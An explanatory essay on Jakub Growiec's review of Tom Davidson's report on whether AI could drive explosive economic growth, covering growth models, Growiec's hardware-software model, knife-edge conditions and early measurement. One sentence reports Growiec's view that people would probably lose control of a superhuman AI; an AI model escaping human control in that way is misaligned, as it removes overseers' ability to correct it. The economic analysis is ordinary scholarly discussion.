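# Jakub Growiec's Review of Tom Davidson's Report on AI and Explosive Economic Growth

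## What did Davidson's report claim, and how did Growiec come to review it?

Jakub Growiec, a Polish macroeconomist, commented on a draft of a long report about artificial intelligence and economic growth by Tom Davidson, a researcher at the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The finished report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), was published in June 2021. It asked whether AI could, before 2100, make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. Open Philanthropy put Growiec's comments online with those of eight other readers. His comments are of interest because he had already built a growth model that runs from pre-industrial times to an economy full of AI, so he could compare Davidson's argument with a worked-out alternative.

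### The question, and why a funder asked it

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Since 1900 it has grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it every 20 to 30 years. Davidson calls growth above 30% a year "explosive." Davidson (2021) noted in a blog post, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, that the economy would double every two or three years at that pace.

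Open Philanthropy was interested because it funds work on the risks of advanced AI and had to decide how much to give that work relative to other causes. This depends partly on how soon "transformative AI" might arrive. In a draft report, Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had defined the term as AI that drives GWP growth to roughly 20–30% a year, and put the chance of it at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Under that definition, if economists had strong reasons to expect 3% growth until 2100, those reasons would also count against Cotra's estimates. So Davidson was mostly checking whether economics rules out explosive growth, which is an easier question than whether it will happen.

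The experts Davidson could find seemed to rule out explosive growth. In the most comprehensive survey of long-run growth forecasts, every respondent thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year to 2100. Davidson gives this limited weight because the respondents rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10, saw growth data only for the twentieth century, and were not asked about AI or extreme outcomes.

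### The argument from very long-run growth

The historical data suggest two different futures. Income per person in the United States has grown steadily at about 2% a year for 150 years, and if that continues, nothing dramatic happens. But over the last 10,000 years, GWP growth has been super-exponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate itself has kept rising. The rate first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. David Roodman, another colleague, fitted a curve to the long series in which each doubling of GWP raises the growth rate by about 46% on average. If one simply extends the curve, growth passes 30% a year around 2043.

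Davidson does not rely on that date. He wants to know what made growth speed up, and whether the same thing could happen again. The usual starting point is a production function, which is a formula for how much output an economy gets from its inputs:

Y = A·K^α·L^β

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and L is labour. The exponents α and β show how strongly output responds to capital and labour. If α is 0.4, β is 0.6, A is 1, and K and L are both 100, then output is 100. Doubling capital and labour is like building a copy of every factory and staffing it with the same number of workers, so output doubles to 200. If technology doubles as well, output reaches 400. Economists call this increasing returns, because doubling all three inputs more than doubles output.

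The reason is that ideas are non-rival, a point Davidson takes from the economist Paul Romer. A machine or a worker can be in only one factory at a time, but any number of factories can use the same solar panel design. The copied factories can therefore use the existing ideas, and any new ideas raise output in all the factories.

Increasing returns speed up growth only if the inputs are *accumulable*, meaning that their stock rises when output rises. For example, suppose output depends on a single accumulable input, with Y = K^1.5, and people invest a tenth of output in more K. When K is 1, output is 1 and the investment raises K by 10%. When K reaches 4, output is 8 and the investment raises K by 20%. The growth rate has doubled, even though people invest the same share of output and use the same technology.

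Capital can accumulate in every growth model, because people invest part of what they produce. In Davidson's account, labour could also accumulate for most of history, because more output meant more food, which supported more people. A larger population had more ideas, which raised output again, and each cycle ran slightly faster than the last.

From about 1880 this stopped working in the richer countries. Birth rates fell even though incomes were rising, which demographers call the demographic transition. Extra output now made people richer and better educated, but no more numerous. This stopped the acceleration because technology gets harder to double as it advances, even though doubling technology and capital alone still multiplies output by about 2.6 in the formula above. Suppose a research team of fixed size adds two units of technology a year. That is growth of 2% when A is 100, but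 only 1% when A is 200. To keep growth at 2% the team has to double, and after 1880 more output no longer brought more people to join it.

Davidson thinks it about 75% likely that rich economies kept up their steady 2% growth over the last century because the number of researchers was itself growing exponentially. If so, income growth should slow as population growth slows, unless there is some new source of research effort.

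AI could be that new source. Davidson asks the reader to imagine that Google announces AI robots that can do any task a human worker can do, at lower cost. The robots' labour adds to human labour, and people can invest output to build more robots, just as they build machines, so labour is accumulable again. The robots can also do research, so rising output can pay for the extra researchers needed as problems get harder. When Davidson puts this scenario into a wide range of growth models, with realistic figures for how quickly ideas get harder to find, growth accelerates as it did before 1880.

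To support the historical half of this story, Davidson cites a test by Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that had been cut off from one another. The regions ranked in the same order by population in 10,000 BCE as by technology in 1500, a match that had a 1 in 120 probability of happening by chance. But five regions is a small sample, and there may be other explanations (Eurasia seems to have started with better plants and animals for farming). Most papers on very long-run growth also give a different account, in which a single structural change around the industrial revolution raised growth from one level to another. Roodman's curve fits that period badly and underestimates growth. Davidson concludes that the loop probably mattered a good deal but was not the only factor. He adds that anyone who prefers the single-change account still has to explain why another such change could not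 happen.

### The argument from capital

Davidson's second route to explosive growth starts from models that economists built to explain growth since 1900, so it needs no ancient data. It changes one assumption in those models, about how easily capital can replace labour. The *elasticity of substitution* measures this. If it is below 1, the two are complementary and the scarcer one limits output, but if it is above 1, enough of one can make up for a lack of the other.

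The difference is large. In an economy with one worker and an elasticity of 0.5, a standard formula gives output as 1/(1/K + 1/L). A hundred machines produce 0.99, and a million still produce less than 1, because there is only one person to work them. With an elasticity of 2, the formula becomes (√K + √L)², so a hundred machines produce 121, and each additional machine adds at least one more unit, however many there are already.

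Davidson makes the same point with laptops. Giving people more and better laptops raises output until there is nobody left to use another one. If AI can also do the user's work, this limit no longer holds back investment. More output can be invested in more capital, which produces more output. If technology is improving at the same time, each new unit of capital also produces more than the last, and the growth rate rises.

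In many of the models, AI can cause explosive growth if it raises the elasticity above 1. Others set a stricter condition. In the model of Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2017), production consists of many tasks, and automating a fixed set of them raises growth only temporarily. Growth stays faster only if automation keeps spreading or becomes complete. Davidson concludes from the literature that AI would have to greatly speed up the automation of a very wide range of tasks in production, in research and in putting new technology to use.

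That range includes a lot of physical work, but Davidson's rough threshold is a "virtual worker", an AI that can do anything a top-quality human could do remotely. He believes such a system would probably lead quickly to the necessary robots, though he leaves his reasons out of the report. This step is important enough to need a defense, especially with Growiec as a reader, because his own model treats physical action and the instructions that guide it as separate inputs.

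### How likely Davidson thought it was

Three of Davidson's probabilities are easy to mix up. The first, and the only one he is prepared to call robust, is a probability above 10% that explosive growth happens this century. He gets it by multiplying two cautious figures, a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time and a chance of more than one third that it then causes explosive growth.

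His best guess for the same event is higher, at about 30%. This figure comes from an appendix in which he defines the event as a period of more than ten years, starting before 2100, with GWP per person growing by over 30% a year. (The main text speaks of total GWP, but at growth rates like these the distinction hardly matters.)

The third figure, about 60%, is the chance of explosive growth if AI robots arrive this century. Davidson thought it 80% likely that such robots would tend to drive explosive growth, and 75% likely that no unforeseen bottleneck would stop them. The product of these is 60%. He put the chance of a virtual worker by 2080 at around 45%. Multiplying this by 60% gives 27%, and a small allowance for explosive growth from some other cause brings the total close to his best guess of 30%.

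Davidson acknowledges that these numbers are uncertain, and writes that on a different day he might have given 15% or 60% for explosive growth. He thought it more likely that growth would slow to below 1.5% a year, and gave that a probability of about 40%. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* describes the report as making a "startling prediction" of 30% growth, which is a stronger claim than Davidson made.

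The 75% deserves particular caution because Davidson says he did very little research on bottlenecks. He also found objections about bottlenecks partly convincing: a few essential tasks that nobody manages to automate could hold back everything else, and regulation, the supply of materials or slow physical experiments could limit how fast a human economy can grow. He accepted that no part of the economy showed signs of explosive growth, and took this as a reason not to expect it within the next 20 years.

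### The reviewers, and Growiec among them

Open Philanthropy had people with relevant expertise read drafts of the report, and it published the comments of those who gave permission. It lists nine such reviews and marks five of them, by Ben Jones, Dietrich Vollrath, Paul Gaggl, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ege Erdil, as reviews of the final version. The other four, by Growiec, Anton Korinek, Phillip Trammell and Ben Garfinkel, have no such mark, and the acknowledgements thank all four reviewers for reviewing drafts in depth. Davidson's page had eight reviews in June 2022, before Erdil's was added.

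Davidson warns that he updated the report significantly after some of the earlier reviews, so a criticism in one of them may concern a passage that no longer exists. Korinek's *Comments on GWP Growth* begins with general remarks and then answers questions set by Open Philanthropy, such as whether 30% growth was the right thing to ask about. Korinek objected that the draft concentrated too much on labour, and that the question that mattered was whether there were increasing returns to all the inputs that can accumulate. Davidson inserted a reply saying that he liked this framing and had edited the report accordingly. The central idea of the published argument therefore owes some of its present form to Korinek's review.

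Growiec works in the Department of Quantitative Economics at SGH Warsaw School of Economics. He was probably approached because Davidson cites him twice in the report. One citation is to a 2007 proof about knife-edge conditions, the exact parameter values that many growth models need to produce steady exponential growth. Growiec spent years on this problem, in *Beyond the Linearity Critique* and then in a 2010 article for the *Journal of Macroeconomics*. The other citation is to his 2020 hardware–software model, which Davidson describes as a unified account of pre-modern growth, the industrial revolution and a digital revolution that has only just begun.

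The second line of work grew out of an interest in very long stretches of history. In *The Digital Era, Viewed From a Perspective of Millennia of Economic Growth*, Growiec compares the present with the hunter-gatherer, agricultural and industrial eras and argues that growth has accelerated from each era to the next. He later developed the model further with Jabłońska and Parteka, on grants from Poland's National Science Centre, and their *Hardware and Software* (2024) gives the fullest version of it.

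Growiec also accepts that AI could transform the economy. In *Existential Risk from Transformative AI*, Growiec (2024) describes the arrival of transformative AI as a filter, beyond which human civilisation will either grow much faster or vanish. In *Sztuczna inteligencja i wzrost gospodarczy w perspektywie technologicznej osobliwości*, a chapter on AI, growth and the technological singularity, Growiec (2026) argues that people would probably lose control of a superhuman general AI if anyone built one.

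## How does Growiec's hardware–software model work, and what does it predict from AI?

Economists usually sort the inputs to production into capital and labour. Growiec sorts them another way. Making anything takes physical action, which uses energy, and instructions for that action, which are information. A bakery needs an oven and a pair of arms, and it also needs a recipe and someone who can tell when the bread is done. Growiec calls whatever performs the action hardware and whatever supplies the instructions software, and writes

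Y = F(X, S)

where Y is output, X is hardware, S is software and F is the production function. People belong on both sides, because a worker has muscles and a brain. So do computers and robots.

Growiec assumes that both inputs to F are essential, so an economy with no hardware or no software produces nothing. He also assumes that they are complementary, with an elasticity of substitution below 1. A simple formula with these properties, made up here for illustration, is Y = 2XS/(X + S). With one unit of each input, output is 1. Raising software to 100 while hardware stays at 1 increases output only to 1.98, and no amount of software can raise it past 2.

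### What goes into each input

In the fullest version of the model, Growiec and colleagues break the two inputs down as follows:

X = ζN + K

S = A(hN + ψχK)

N is the number of workers, and ζ is the physical labour each supplies. K is physical capital, such as looms and data centres. A share χ of this capital is programmable (computers, robots and other devices with chips), and Growiec calls that part compute. On the software side, h is the workers' average skill, ψ is the quality of the algorithms, and A is the stock of technological knowledge, which both people and machines can use.

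Suppose 100 workers each supply one unit of physical labour and one unit of skill. They have 900 units of capital, a fifth of which is programmable. If ψ is 0.5 and A is 2, hardware is 100 + 900 = 1,000 and software is 2 × (100 + 90) = 380. Machines supply 90% of the hardware but only 47% of the software.

A rise in the first percentage is mechanization, and a rise in the second is automation. Growiec (2023), in *Industry 4.0?*, gives the excavator as an example of mechanization, because it replaces the muscle power of a man digging with a shovel. Microsoft Excel is an example of automation, because it does sums that a clerk would otherwise do mentally.

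Given this distinction, Growiec and colleagues see "false comfort" in the argument that new jobs will replace those lost to AI because this happened in the industrial revolution. When machines took over physical labour, demand rose for work that people did with their brains. We can learn little from that history about what happens when machines take over the brainwork too.

The machine part of software can also grow much faster than the human part because a program, unlike a person's skills, can be copied to every computer at almost no cost.

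### Earlier economies as special cases

The same formula describes older economies if some of its terms are zero or fixed. Before about 1800 there were no computers (χ = 0) and few machines with their own source of energy, so K was essentially land. Hardware per worker hardly changed, so output per worker had a ceiling, however much people learned.

Engines removed that ceiling by letting K grow. Once machines do nearly all the physical work but people still do all the thinking, the formula becomes Y = F(K, AhN). This is the standard textbook model, in which capital and labour are the inputs and technology makes labour more productive. Human thinking became the scarce input, which Growiec and colleagues use to explain the long rise in wages and returns to education. They date the start of the digital economy to around 1980, when χ rose above zero and machines started to supply some of the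 software.

Growiec and colleagues take each of these revolutions as given and work out the trends that follow, so their model does not explain why any of them happened. Davidson's feedback loop between people and ideas, by contrast, is meant to explain the acceleration itself. The model's agreement with history is therefore only modest support for its forecasts, since each new era adds a term to the formula.

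### Partial and full automation

Adding hN to ψχK treats human and machine thinking as interchangeable. That may be reasonable for a single simple task, but most work has several steps that depend on one another. In *Automation, Partial and Full* (2021), Growiec therefore models a task with two complementary steps and examines what changes when machines can do both.

The made-up formula shows how large the change can be. Suppose one person and 100 machines work on a task, and the machines can do only the first step. Output is 1.98, and hiring a second person would almost double it. If the machines become able to do the second step as well, the person and the machines can split evenly between the steps, and output rises to 50.5. A second person would then add only half a unit.

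So automation makes people more valuable until no essential step needs them, and then makes them less valuable. Growiec's example is photography. Kodak employed about 145,000 people at its peak, after decades of partial automation, whereas a team of fifteen founded Instagram, where sharing a picture needs no staff. He also contrasts the bookseller Borders with Amazon, but that example fits the theory less well because Amazon depends on many warehouse workers and drivers.

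To model partial automation across the whole economy, Growiec replaces the sum inside S with a function in which human and machine thinking are complementary. As machines multiply, software then approaches γAhN, where γ is a constant, and output approaches F(K, γAhN), which has the same form as in the industrial economy. If population is stable and skills have reached their limit, lasting growth has to come from A. If A grows by 2% a year, output and capital eventually grow by 2% a year too, even if people buy more computers.

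### The limit under full automation

Under full automation, the stock of machines eventually becomes so large that the human terms hardly matter. Hardware is then roughly K and software roughly AψχK. Growiec also assumes constant returns to hardware and software, meaning that doubling both exactly doubles output. This allows K to move outside the function:

Y = F(K, AψχK) = K · F(1, Aψχ)

As knowledge grows, software becomes abundant relative to hardware, and F(1, Aψχ) approaches a ceiling. Call this ceiling B, the output per unit of hardware when software is abundant. (In the made-up formula, B is 2.) If people invest a share s of output and a share δ of the machines wears out each year, the machine stock grows at

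sY/K − δ, which approaches sB − δ

With s = 0.25, B = 1.4 and δ = 0.05, the machines' long-run growth rate, sB − δ, is 0.35 − 0.05, or 30% a year, which is Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. Output can grow faster for a while as F(1, Aψχ) rises towards B, but in the long run it grows at the same rate as the machines. *Industry 4.0?* derives the same formula, with B written as the product of two constants.

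A value of 1.4 for B is high, since it means that machines produce 1.4 times their own value every year. In rich countries today, capital is worth roughly three years of output, so the corresponding figure is about a third, and the formula gives growth of only about 3%. To reach 30%, full automation would have to raise the yield of each machine about fourfold. This is conceivable, since a shortage of people to direct the machines partly limits the yield now, but automation alone does not guarantee it.

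Growiec bases his growth figures on the historical growth of computing under Moore's law, not on an estimate of B. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) put that growth at 20–30% a year and expect a fully automated economy to move towards the same pace. Growiec and colleagues give the same range and equate it with doubling every two to three years, but doubling at that pace means growth of 26–41% a year. The forecast could therefore be above or below Davidson's threshold.

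This step has a gap, because computing grew that fast while it was a small part of the economy and the rest of the economy paid for it. If compute made up most of the capital stock, its own output would have to fund its expansion, and growth would be limited to sB − δ. The model also assumes that energy, raw materials and data never run short, so the actual limit could be lower.

In the model, income goes disproportionately to whichever input is scarce. Under full automation that input is compute, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Growiec and colleagues expect wages to stay flat while output booms if AI is a perfect substitute for human thinking and markets are competitive. If AI is an imperfect substitute, wages could rise, but more slowly than output.

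### From standstill to singularity

Whether any of this happens depends first on whether machines can do every essential task. If they cannot, the outcome depends on research, which also uses hardware and software in the model. The table combines four scenarios from Growiec and colleagues with a fifth, the standstill, from *Industry 4.0?*.

| Scenario | Full automation? | Other conditions | Long-run growth |
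|---|---|---|---|
| Standstill | No | Existing knowledge helps research less than it helps production, and old knowledge decays | Zero |
| Secular stagnation | No | As above, but knowledge does not decay | Positive but always slowing |
| Balanced growth | No | Existing knowledge helps research at least as much as production | About 2–3% a year, or slightly more |
| Accelerated growth | Yes | None | 20–30% a year, if compute keeps its historical pace |
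| Technological singularity | Yes | A new and far more productive kind of programmable hardware | Perhaps ten times faster again |

Growiec and colleagues treat accelerated growth as their baseline. They justify this choice with surveys of AI researchers and arguments from philosophy, economics and other fields, because full automation is an assumption of the model rather than a result. In 2023, Growiec judged that automation was still only partial and that adaptive, general-purpose AI seemed to be the only way to complete it.

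The condition is slightly weaker than the table suggests. Growiec and Prettner report that fully automating either production or research is enough. If machines do all the research, knowledge can grow so quickly that the people still needed in production stop being the limit. But Growiec and Prettner also count management, politics and military command among the essential tasks. If people keep making those decisions, they remain the bottleneck, so in this model a society that insists on human control gives up most of the acceleration. (This treats high-level decisions as something the economy needs more of as it grows, which is debatable. A board that meets once a month can oversee a small company or a very large one.)

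The claim that partial automation cannot produce the acceleration is also open to doubt. In his lecture slides *Hardware, Software, and the Future of Economic Growth*, Growiec (2025) considers a version of the model in which research uses machines and existing knowledge raises the output of research as a whole. Growth then reaches the full-automation rate, sB − δ, even though people remain essential, because knowledge grows faster than the machine stock and makes each person so productive that hardware becomes the scarce input.

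*Industry 4.0?* avoids this result by letting knowledge improve only the software used in research. Growiec makes this choice because the other version implicitly makes research hardware more efficient without limit, which the laws of thermodynamics rule out. With this change, partial automation produces no clear acceleration. The prediction therefore depends heavily on how past discoveries help new ones, which Growiec decides by an argument from physics rather than by measurement.

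### Where technology enters the formula

Davidson's starting formula, Y = A·K^α·L^β, applies technology to both capital and labour. If robots, which can be accumulated, replace labour and the two exponents sum to 1, the formula becomes Y = A·K, leaving out a constant. The machine stock then grows at sA − δ, a rate that keeps rising as long as technology improves. In Growiec's model, the corresponding rate is s·F(1, Aψχ) − δ, which cannot rise above sB − δ.

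The difference between the two models is small at first and widens as A rises. With s still at 0.25, δ still at 0.05, ψχ set to 1 and the made-up formula for F, the machine stock grows by 20% a year in both models when A is 1. When A is 2, it grows by 45% in Davidson's model and 28% in Growiec's. When A is 10, it grows by 245% in Davidson's and 40% in Growiec's, where growth never passes 45% however large A becomes.

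Growiec's model has a ceiling on output because technology (A) improves only software and software is a poor substitute for hardware. Both conditions are needed, because if the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1, as in Davidson's formula, improving one input without limit raises output without limit. Growiec assumes instead that a given amount of equipment has a maximum output, however clever its instructions.

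Growiec and colleagues give two reasons for keeping technology out of the hardware term. First, new technology is information, so by definition it belongs in software, and a lorry that carries twice the load counts as more capital. Second, physics sets a minimum energy for any action, even computation (Landauer's principle), so machines cannot become more efficient forever.

If hardware did keep improving, B would rise with it. Doubling what each unit can do would raise the 30% limit to 65%, and doubling it again would raise it to 135%. Growth would be super-exponential, as in Davidson's formula. Growiec's slides show this result in every case of full automation and some cases of partial automation.

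The physical argument is convincing about the very long run, but Davidson asked about a period of ten years or so sometime before 2100. Growiec and colleagues note that the energy computers need for a given amount of work has halved about every year and a half for 60 years. These gains must end eventually, but they could raise growth for a long time first.

Counting better machines as more capital does not remove the problem either. If the same money buys twice as much computing, the machine stock grows as though B had doubled. Growiec's equation for capital leaves this out, because in it one unit of output always buys one unit of hardware.

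The growth rate also stays steady only if returns to scale are exactly constant. If doubling hardware and software slightly more than doubled output, growth would keep accelerating, and if it slightly less than doubled output, growth would fade. Growiec had studied such knife-edge conditions in earlier work. He and his colleagues adopt the usual defence of constant returns, which is that building an identical copy of a factory should double output.

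### Which parts existed before the review

Growiec published the core of the model in *The Hardware-Software Model* (2019), more than two years before Davidson's June 2021 report. It treats hardware and software as complementary inputs and separates mechanization from automation. In *What Will Drive Long-Run Growth in the Digital Age?* (September 2020), Growiec argued that the accumulation of programmable hardware would become the engine of growth if machines could do all essential production or research tasks. Otherwise, research would remain the main engine. He also named improvements in hardware as a possible further source of acceleration. His two-step model of partial automation was available the same year in a working paper, *Automation, Partial and Full* (2020).

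Other parts of this work came too late for the review. In 2023, Growiec added the decay of knowledge and the rule that knowledge improves only the software used in research. *Hardware and Software over the Course of Long-Run Growth* (Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka, 2023), a working paper on the theory and evidence, appeared in September of that year. Growiec's work with Prettner on weighing growth against extinction risk followed in 2025.

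## Where does the review agree with Davidson, where does it object, and what did Davidson reply?

Davidson's report links to Growiec's review as an online document, but the link did not open in December 2026 and searches found no other copy. Growiec's comments, and any replies Davidson added to them, are therefore unknown. Growiec's and Davidson's published work can still be compared, though some of Growiec's came out after the review.

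Korinek's review shows that Open Philanthropy asked at least one reader of a draft, among other things, whether it had missed anything important, whether its argument about knife-edge conditions was convincing, and when to trust models that predict explosive growth. Growiec may have received the same questions. The one about knife-edge conditions would have suited him best, because the report relies on a theorem he proved.

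### Where their published positions agree

Growiec and Davidson agree that growth could rise about tenfold if machines could do everything people do in production and research. Davidson's threshold for explosive growth is 30% a year, which is the top of Growiec's range of 20–30%, so the two could expect the same future and still disagree about whether to call it explosive.

Growiec and Davidson also agree that growth depends on inputs that can accumulate. After Korinek's comments, Davidson shifted his argument from labour to all such inputs. This brought it closer to Growiec's model, because machines in that model can multiply while the population stays constant.

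Davidson's "virtual worker" is an AI that can do any remote job. In Growiec's model, an AI that did all the cognitive work would be enough for full automation. The model separates instructions from physical action, but its formula for hardware adds human physical labour to machines, so machines can completely replace human physical labour once something can direct them. The model would support an objection to the virtual worker only if Growiec added physical tasks that only people can do.

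Both men also take slow growth seriously. If neither AI robots nor anything with a similar effect arrives, Davidson gives a 65% chance that growth keeps slowing and only a 2% chance that it becomes explosive for some other reason, such as computers running copies of human minds. Growiec's scenarios for partial automation also include stagnation. The two men differ more on whether AI will be able to replace human workers. Growiec and colleagues expect full automation, whereas Davidson thought a virtual worker by 2080 slightly less likely than not.

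### Why steady growth needs an exact condition

Growiec's theorem concerns a problem that is easiest to see in a model with one equation. Suppose technology, A, grows according to

dA/dt = A^φ

The left side is the amount of new technology per unit of time, and φ describes how much existing technology helps to produce it. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, A^(φ−1). If φ is 1, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If φ is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, and technology becomes infinite in a finite time. If φ is below 1, the growth rate falls towards zero, although technology keeps improving.

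If we multiply the right side by 0.02 and start A at 1, growth begins at 2% a year. After t years the growth rate is 0.02/(1 − 0.02(φ−1)t). This formula gives the following results.

| φ | Growth rate after 80 years | Eventual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1% | Growth rate falls to zero |
| 0.99 | 1.97% | Growth rate falls to zero |
| 1 | 2% | Growth stays at 2% |
| 1.01 | 2.03% | Infinite technology after 5,000 years |
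| 1.5 | 10% | Infinite technology after 100 years |

Growth stays steady forever only if φ is exactly 1. But if φ is very close to 1, nobody would notice the difference for centuries, so the condition is much less strict for the period to 2100.

Richer models mostly don't avoid the problem. As Davidson describes it, Growiec's 2007 paper, *Beyond the Linearity Critique*, proves that a wide class of endogenous growth models (models that try to explain what ultimately drives growth) can produce constant exponential growth only under a knife-edge condition. The paper generalizes an earlier proof by Christiaans.

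Two equations are enough to show why adding variables does not help. Let technology and capital, K, each contribute to the growth of the other:

dA/dt = A^φ·K^λ

dK/dt = A^σ·K^β

Here λ is how much capital helps research, σ is how much technology helps production, and β is how strongly output responds to capital. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find as technology advances, which slows technology's growth rate. For that rate to stay constant, the growing stock of capital has to offset the slowdown exactly, so λ times the growth rate of K must equal (1−φ) times the growth rate of A. By the same reasoning, σ times the growth rate of A must equal (1−β) times the growth rate of K. Multiplying these two requirements together and cancelling the growth rates leaves

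λσ = (1−φ)(1−β)

The left side measures how strongly technology and capital reinforce each other, and the right side measures how much diminishing returns slow growth. Steady growth still requires an exact condition, though the second equation has changed what that condition is. If all four parameters are 0.5, both sides are 0.25 and growth can be steady. If λ rises to 0.51, growth accelerates without limit, and if it falls to 0.49, growth fades.

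### One theorem, two uses

Economists had been using such conditions to criticise particular models, an objection called the "linearity critique" because φ = 1 makes the equation for technology linear. In a 2007 paper, Growiec argued that linearity is not a valid reason to reject a model. Any rival that also produces steady growth must have an exact condition of its own, so the critique applies equally to both. His 2010 article, *Knife-Edge Conditions in the Modeling of Long-Run Growth Regularities*, extends the analysis from exponential growth to other regular patterns.

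Davidson uses the theorem for a different purpose. In the report on the Open Philanthropy website, he argues that if steady growth always needs an exact condition, and popular models give no good reason for it to hold, one should hesitate to expect steady growth for the rest of the century. He acknowledges that the proof does not show that every such condition is implausible, since some mechanism might keep the parameter at the right value.

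The two uses are compatible. Growiec is choosing between models that all have to fit 150 years of steady growth in income per person, while Davidson is asking whether that steady growth will last. Davidson's inference is weaker, because an economy can be slightly off the exact value and still look steady until 2100. To expect a visible change by then, he needs evidence that the parameters are far from that value or that something will move them.

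Korinek answered that any theory with predictive power imposes knife-edge restrictions, and that what matters is whether they are plausible and fit the evidence.

Davidson does look for plausible mechanisms, and he prefers one based on population growth. In a model by the economist Charles Jones, φ is below 1, but the number of researchers also grows. Technology then grows at λ/(1−φ) times the growth rate of the research workforce, where λ now describes how much extra researchers add. If both parameters are 0.5, a workforce growing by 2% a year gives technology growth of 2%. φ does not need an exact value, but the workforce has to keep growing at a constant rate. Davidson doubts that it will, so the knife-edge argument makes him lean towards expecting slower growth without a boost from AI.

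Pietro Peretto's model in *Robust Endogenous Growth* replaces the exact condition with market incentives. Its research has increasing returns, which would normally make growth accelerate, but new firms keep entering, so the research money is divided among more of them. If total research spending and the number of firms both double, each firm's budget and the growth rate stay the same. Davidson objects that the number of firms would have to grow faster than the population, even though many markets are becoming more concentrated. The model also implies that a ban on new firms would send output to infinity. Even so, the model led him to consider exponential growth slightly more likely, because other pressures might have the same balancing effect.

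One such pressure appears in a model by Oded Galor and David Weil, which Davidson discusses in an appendix. When technology advances faster, education becomes more valuable, so parents have fewer children and educate them more. Slower population growth then slows technology again. But this steadies growth only while research depends on people. If AI systems could substitute perfectly for human workers, parents' decisions would no longer limit the workforce.

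### What happens when machines do all the work

The two-equation condition also helps explain why Growiec and Davidson expect different results from full automation. Let K be a stock of machines that can do any job and don't wear out. In Davidson's version, doubling the machines doubles output, so β is 1 and (1−φ)(1−β) is zero. As long as more machines speed up research and better technology raises output, λσ is above zero, so growth accelerates even if ideas get much harder to find.

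This result does not depend on β being exactly 1. Suppose φ is −1, so that doubling technology halves the amount of new technology the same machines can produce, and set λ to 0.5 and σ to 1. If β is 0.95, the reinforcement is 0.5 and the drag is 0.1, so growth still accelerates. Many combinations of parameters produce acceleration because the reinforcement only has to exceed the drag, whereas for steady growth the two must be exactly equal.

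In Growiec's model β is also 1, but σ shrinks towards zero, because better instructions add almost nothing to a machine's output once software is abundant. Both sides of the condition are then zero, and growth settles at a steady rate. β is exactly 1 because he assumes constant returns, which is the kind of condition his theorem describes.

By the standard of his 2007 paper, this is no reason to reject the model. But anyone who shares Davidson's doubts about steady growth should apply them here as well, and more strongly, because a small error matters sooner in a fast-growing economy. Suppose the machine stock starts out growing by 30% a year. If β is really 0.99, growth falls to 23% after a century. If it is 1.01, growth reaches 43% after a century and becomes infinite after about 333 years. (At 2% growth, the same error in φ took 5,000 years to produce an infinity.)

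Over the roughly ten years that Davidson's definition requires, however, these errors move growth only to about 29% or 31%. The value of σ therefore matters much more for his question than whether returns are exactly constant.

### Davidson's replies to Korinek

Korinek warned that growth models summarise processes nobody fully understands, so a pattern can stop unexpectedly. He compared them to a forecast of animal size made in the age of the dinosaurs, which would have predicted creatures tall enough to reach the Moon. Growiec's model shares this weakness, which Davidson discussed in a reply to Korinek. Korinek preferred to explain the industrial revolution as a structural break, and he thought several unrelated processes might have produced the historical acceleration.

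Davidson agreed, and wrote that the report now made clear that all the growth models might omit key dynamics. This only partly answers the objection, because the revised report still bases its case for explosive growth largely on those models. Growiec's account of separate technological eras is closer to Korinek's idea of structural breaks than to Davidson's continuous feedback loop. The same warning applies to that account, because a future break could add an input or a limit missing from Growiec's formula.

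Korinek also questioned whether GWP was the right measure. National accounts count consumption and investment, so they include a new server farm but exclude most of the energy and maintenance that an AI system uses, because these are intermediate goods. He imagined two islands trading with each other, one inhabited by humans and the other by AIs. The AI economy almost doubles every year, while the humans buy a few remarkable services, pay more for energy and record only modest growth. Korinek considered this one of the central scenarios, and Davidson inserted no reply to it. Growiec's model cannot represent this scenario, because people in the model consume whatever output they do not invest and so share in any boom that the machines produce.

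## Does the evidence since 2021 point to hardware as the limit on growth?

Growiec's forecast depends on software becoming abundant relative to hardware, and on the shortage of hardware holding back output. In 2024 Growiec and colleagues published a first attempt to measure the two inputs, for the United States from 1968 to 2019. Their figures give some support to the idea that software is growing faster than hardware, but they can't show that hardware would then limit growth.

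### Measuring the two inputs

National statistics record hours worked and money invested, so Growiec and colleagues had to split both into hardware and software. They split labour using O*NET, an American database of almost 1,000 occupations. They scored how important manual tasks are in each occupation, counted the rest of the work as cognitive, and applied these shares to the hours worked.

Capital was harder to split. They counted buildings entirely as hardware and intellectual property entirely as software. For 25 types of equipment, they counted a larger share as hardware the more manual the users' jobs were. Under this rule, a tractor would be mostly hardware, even if it contains a lot of code. They call the rule tentative. Finally, they assumed that technology makes all software, human and digital, 1.5% more productive every year.

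The first two columns below show their main estimates. The last column comes from a second version, which allows the tasks within each job to change over time.

| Input | Growth per year | Contribution to GDP growth (percentage points) | Contribution if tasks change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cognitive work | 2.8% | 1.13 | 1.14 |
| Digital software | 4.8% | 0.75 | 1.28 |
| Physical capital | 2.8% | 0.64 | 0.34 |
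| Human physical labour | 0.8% | 0.17 | −0.11 |

GDP grew by 2.7% a year, and in the main version, human cognitive work contributed the most to this growth. Software as a whole grew by 3.5% a year and hardware by 1.8%. Machines' share of hardware rose by about 60% over the period, and digital software's share of all software rose by about 88%, clearly accelerating after the early 2000s.

Most of the gap between software growth of 3.5% a year and hardware growth of 1.8% comes from an assumption. The model adds 1.5 points a year for improving technology, and applies this only to software. Without that assumption, software grew by 2.0% a year, only slightly faster than hardware.

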